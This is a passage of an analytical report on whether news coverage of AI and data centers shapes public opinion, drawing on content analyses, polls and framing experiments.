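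Public concern about AI's environmental harm is harder to explain by agenda setting. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 articles about harms from AI, published by national outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half mentioned societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, a third mentioned legal risks such as privacy violations, and 7% mentioned threats to humanity's existence. Fewer than 2% mentioned the environment. Yet by July 2025, 41% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact.

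People may have picked up this concern from local news or social media, which the study didn't cover. Allaham and colleagues also had to leave out paywalled articles, and some American newspapers with paywalls did cover the subject. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, found that environmental impact was one of eight main frames in 300 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*. Or many people may have hardly thought about the environmental impact until a pollster brought it up.

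Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental risks in 2.4% of articles, compared with 0.7% for right-leaning ones. This fits the larger rise in opposition to data centers among Democratic voters, though the outlets may just be giving their audiences what they want.

### Whether coverage turned before opinion did

The evidence doesn't clearly show that coverage turned negative before the public did, as we would expect if framing drove opinion. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, but Paluch found that the tone of coverage declined only slightly over seven years. Paluch also found no reliable overall change between the month before ChatGPT's release and the month after.

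But most of the rise in concern must have come after that month, perhaps around the time of the open letter and the statement on extinction. Neither a seven-year trend nor a two-month window can show what happened to coverage that spring. The only release followed by a significant fall in tone was GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that few people outside the field noticed. It came out in mid-2020, when much of the news was grim for other reasons.

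Democrats were less concerned about AI than Republicans in 2021 but more concerned by 2026. If the tone of news coverage had caused this reversal, tone should have worsened more in left-leaning outlets than in right-leaning ones. Paluch found no such difference in the long-run decline in tone. After ChatGPT's release, tone changed more favorably in left-leaning and centrist outlets than in right-leaning ones. This is some evidence against tone as the main cause, although people don't read only outlets that share their politics.

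Later years also show no consistent order between changes in coverage and changes in opinion. In Gallup's surveys, the share who see more harm than good in AI fell by nine percentage points between 2023 and 2024, although there is no sign that coverage was improving. It rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026, as coverage worldwide was becoming more negative. Pew's figure barely changed in either period.

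CARMA's survey seems to show opinion moving in the opposite direction from coverage. Among people who chose an emotion as the one they felt most strongly about AI's impact on society, the share choosing trust rose from 28% in 2025 to 33% in 2026. Sanchis suggests that everyday experience, not just headlines, is increasingly shaping people's views.

This is weak evidence that people came to like AI more. Trust was one option in a list that also included excitement, so someone whose answer changed from excitement to trust would raise the trust figure without thinking better of AI. The Ipsos AI Monitor found that opinion of AI worsened over the same year in most of the countries it tracks.

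Sanchis also suggests that the news may be partly responsible, with stories about AI as a "trusted partner" raising trust. But if positive stories can raise trust, the large increase in negative ones should have lowered it. An explanation that relies on news coverage when it is positive and on everyday experience when coverage is negative can fit any result.

CARMA's questions about autonomous weapons give a better reason to doubt that people simply absorb the tone of the news. Coverage of these weapons was overwhelmingly negative, yet more than a third of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with them.

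### Coverage of data centers

Much of the available analysis of data-center coverage comes from INK, a public relations agency for technology and energy companies. In one of its earlier analyses, media mentions of data centers had more than doubled in a year. Half of the coverage in leading outlets touched on energy, but 80% to 90% of coverage was neutral or positive. According to *2026 Data Center Report Analyzes New Challenges Shaping Industry Narratives* (Haughey, 2026), the media had "largely turned skeptical" by June 2026, and there was more local coverage than national.

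Opinion and coverage seem to have changed at roughly the same time, and those dates don't show which changed first. In Heatmap's polls, opposition to a local data center was already rising by February 2026 and rose fastest that spring.

INK's *Media trends analysis* found that coverage of data centers grew by 51% in six months and that community opposition became one of the defining themes of that coverage. When residents fill a meeting hall to oppose a data center and a reporter writes about it, people in other counties learn that they can fight one too, so the news spreads opposition that it didn't start.

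Counting negative articles may miss some of the most influential coverage. A neutral report that a planned data center will draw 500,000 gallons of water a day could alarm a small town more than a hostile editorial would. It may also leave readers unsure what the number covers. Public debate often doesn't distinguish the water that cools data centers from the water that power plants use to make their electricity, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026).

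In some places the problem is too little coverage. Nearly three years after Meta's deal for a data center in El Paso, Texas, went through, a reporter there told Columbia Journalism Review that he probably could have looked at it more closely, and spoke of the need to "scour the agendas" of the water utility and city council. If residents learn about a project only when construction begins, their anger may come more from the lack of earlier coverage than from the tone of the news.

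### What happens when people read an article about AI

Experiments avoid the question of whether coverage or opinion came first, because researchers decide who reads what. In one experiment, the 1,330 Americans whom Palm and colleagues surveyed in May 2024 were the control group and read only a short definition of AI. Another 829 people read the definition and a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, and 877 read the definition and a 405-word one about its risks.

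All participants then rated AI's future effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 to 7. The article about benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the one about risks lowered it by 0.80. Support for further development of AI also fell more after the article about risks than it rose after the one about benefits.

These effects are probably larger than those of an ordinary news story, because the articles covered nearly the same topics as the survey questions that followed. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, as many real readers do.

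Much shorter messages have much smaller effects. In 2021 Bingaman and others published an experiment with one-sentence versions of the social progress and Pandora's box frames. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw neither sentence, 59% among those who saw the positive one and 55% among those who saw the negative one.

The longer negative article also affected attitudes that weren't about AI. It lowered trust in science by 0.22 points and increased agreement with the precautionary principle by 0.31. People who are cautious about new technology in general tend to worry more about AI, but the experiment shows that alarm about AI can also make people more cautious in general. This weakens one argument for the second link, because the correlation doesn't establish that the caution came first.

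Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, recruited 2,142 Americans online and gave most of them a short text about AI and the environment. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The average was about 9 among people who read no text. A text about how AI could save energy in buildings raised it by 21 points, and one comparing AI's electricity use with that of whole countries lowered it by 29. Whether the text cited a scientist or a news article made little difference.

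The negative text also made people think worse of AI in general. Their ratings of AI's impact on humanity fell by 10.5 points, about a third of the effect on their environmental ratings. Ratings of AI's impact on their own life and work fell by less than six points, and those results did not hold up in every version of the analysis. The positive text had no clear effect on any of these ratings, possibly because it dealt only with buildings, while the negative text was about AI as a whole.

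In this experiment, people came to dislike AI after reading about electricity. Dislike of AI and complaints about electricity could therefore be correlated even if every complaint were sincere. Commentators usually suppose instead that people complain about electricity because they dislike AI.

But this effect looks weak outside the experiment. Coverage of data centers grew fast in the first half of 2026, and much of it was about power and water, yet views of AI hardly changed in the Annenberg surveys.

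### Judging the article and judging the technology

Readers can see that an article is alarming without becoming alarmed themselves. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) reports a study in which 1,151 Germans were each given a short newspaper article about robots that work alongside people in factories. The articles covered safety, job security or workers' autonomy, each in a positive or negative version. Participants rated the article on scales such as "reassuring" to "frightening", then gave their views of these robots in general.

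Whether the article was positive or negative accounted for about 38% of the variation in how people rated the article, but only 5% of the variation in what they thought of the robots. (Both figures refer to the combination of answers that best separates the two groups.) On a 100-point scale, readers of a positive article rated the robots' overall value three points higher than readers of a negative one, and the two groups' ratings of risk differed by nearly six points.

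Brodeur and colleagues asked readers what the text had said about AI's environmental impact. On average, readers of the positive versions rated the text's view above +70, and readers of the negative versions rated it below −70. These ratings differed by more than 140 points, while the two groups' own opinions differed by about 50. A researcher who measures only whether people noticed an article's slant will therefore greatly overestimate how much it persuaded them.

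The experiments described so far changed the facts as well as the emphasis. In the German study, one article stated that serious injuries would fall by 30%, and its counterpart stated that they would rise by 30%. Readers who believed them had good reason to reach different conclusions, so the effects may be due more to information than to framing.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. For each topic, the facts stayed the same and only the wording changed. Some versions used human terms, such as how models "think", and others referred to the underlying mechanisms.

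Participants answered questions before and after reading. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to their views on its effect on society, safety testing, the replacement of workers or responsibility for harm. In a single sitting, such language doesn't seem to change opinion on these questions, though critics have long worried that it misleads the public.

Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophic risks. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that topic before and after, which may have hidden a change. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

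### How large and lasting the effects are

The experiments used different scales, so the table gives each change as a share of the scale's full length. The last row compares readers of negative articles with readers of positive ones. The other rows compare readers with people who read only a definition or nothing.

| What people read | What they judged | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article on AI's risks | AI's effect on jobs, health care and other areas | −13% |
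| Article on AI's benefits | The same | +7% |
| Text on AI's electricity use | AI's effect on the environment | −15% |
| Text on AI's electricity use | AI's effect on humanity | −5% |
| Text on AI saving energy | AI's effect on the environment | +10% |
| Text on AI saving energy | AI's effect on humanity | +1% (could be chance) |
| Negative instead of positive article on factory robots | The robots' overall value | −3% |

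Negative texts about AI had larger effects than positive ones. Readers' beliefs about whatever the text described changed much more than their broader attitudes.

None of these researchers tested the same people again a week later, so the effects could have faded within a day. Participants also read only one side, whereas people who follow the news see both and skip what doesn't interest them. Existing attitudes may matter more than news coverage. In Belgian experiments by Kleizen and others, people's earlier views of government, privacy and AI influenced their answers more than the information they received.

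A rough calculation suggests how much the recent souring of coverage might matter. Suppose that reading only negative articles would lower someone's view of AI by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale, as one article did in the American experiment. Suppose also that reading only positive articles would raise it by 0.4, and that a mixture has a proportionate effect. The negative share of coverage rose by 15 percentage points in CARMA's data and the positive share fell by 10, so the predicted change is

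−0.8 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.10 = −0.16 points,

or less than 3% of the scale. The true figure would be higher if the effects of many articles build up, and lower if each one fades quickly.

Cultivation researchers study whether the effects of media exposure build up over time. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) examines how exposure to AI in news and entertainment relates to people's expectations of AI that could match humans at most intellectual tasks. Such research separates "first-order" effects on estimates of facts, such as how quickly AI will develop, from "second-order" effects on attitudes, such as fear. But the study measures associations, which could arise because people who already find AI frightening may choose to watch films about it.

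Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people several times, recording which outlets they follow and comparing their answers with what those outlets published between interviews. If coverage changes opinion, attitudes to AI should worsen most among people whose usual outlets have turned negative.

### Whether the proxy claim could make itself true

Some news stories now frame data-center protests as really being about AI. Vox made that claim in a headline, and Axios has called data centers the face of the backlash against AI. Such stories could help create the attitude they describe, because a reader who had thought of a data center as a large, noisy building may learn from them that AI runs there and that people who distrust AI oppose data centers.

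The experiments give some idea of when this might happen. Describing a protest in slightly different words would probably change little. But the story contains a new fact for readers who didn't know what data centers have to do with AI, and texts with new facts had the larger effects. This fact could matter to them because ITIF's poll found less support for data centers that train AI than for those with other uses.

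Teaching people the connection between AI and data centers wouldn't necessarily increase opposition overall. People who like AI might become more willing to accept a data center, while people who dislike it become less willing. The clearest sign that people had made the connection would be a stronger correlation between their attitudes to AI and to data centers. The Annenberg surveys showed little sign of this by July 2026, since heavy users of AI viewed it more positively than nonusers did but opposed local data centers almost as much.

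If the correlation does grow, the first link could go from mostly false in 2025 to largely true a few years later, partly because so many people had repeated it. Commentators would then seem to have been right all along, and a survey taken at that point couldn't show that they had been mostly wrong in 2025.

An experiment could test whether attributing data-center protests to fear of AI teaches people to link their views of data centers to their views of AI. Researchers would first measure people's views of AI. They would then give one group a report that attributes a data-center protest to fear of AI, and another group the same report with water and electricity bills as the cause. A few weeks later, they would ask both groups about a data center in their area, without mentioning AI. If the first report does teach people to make the link, their earlier views of AI should predict opposition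 better in the first group than in the second.
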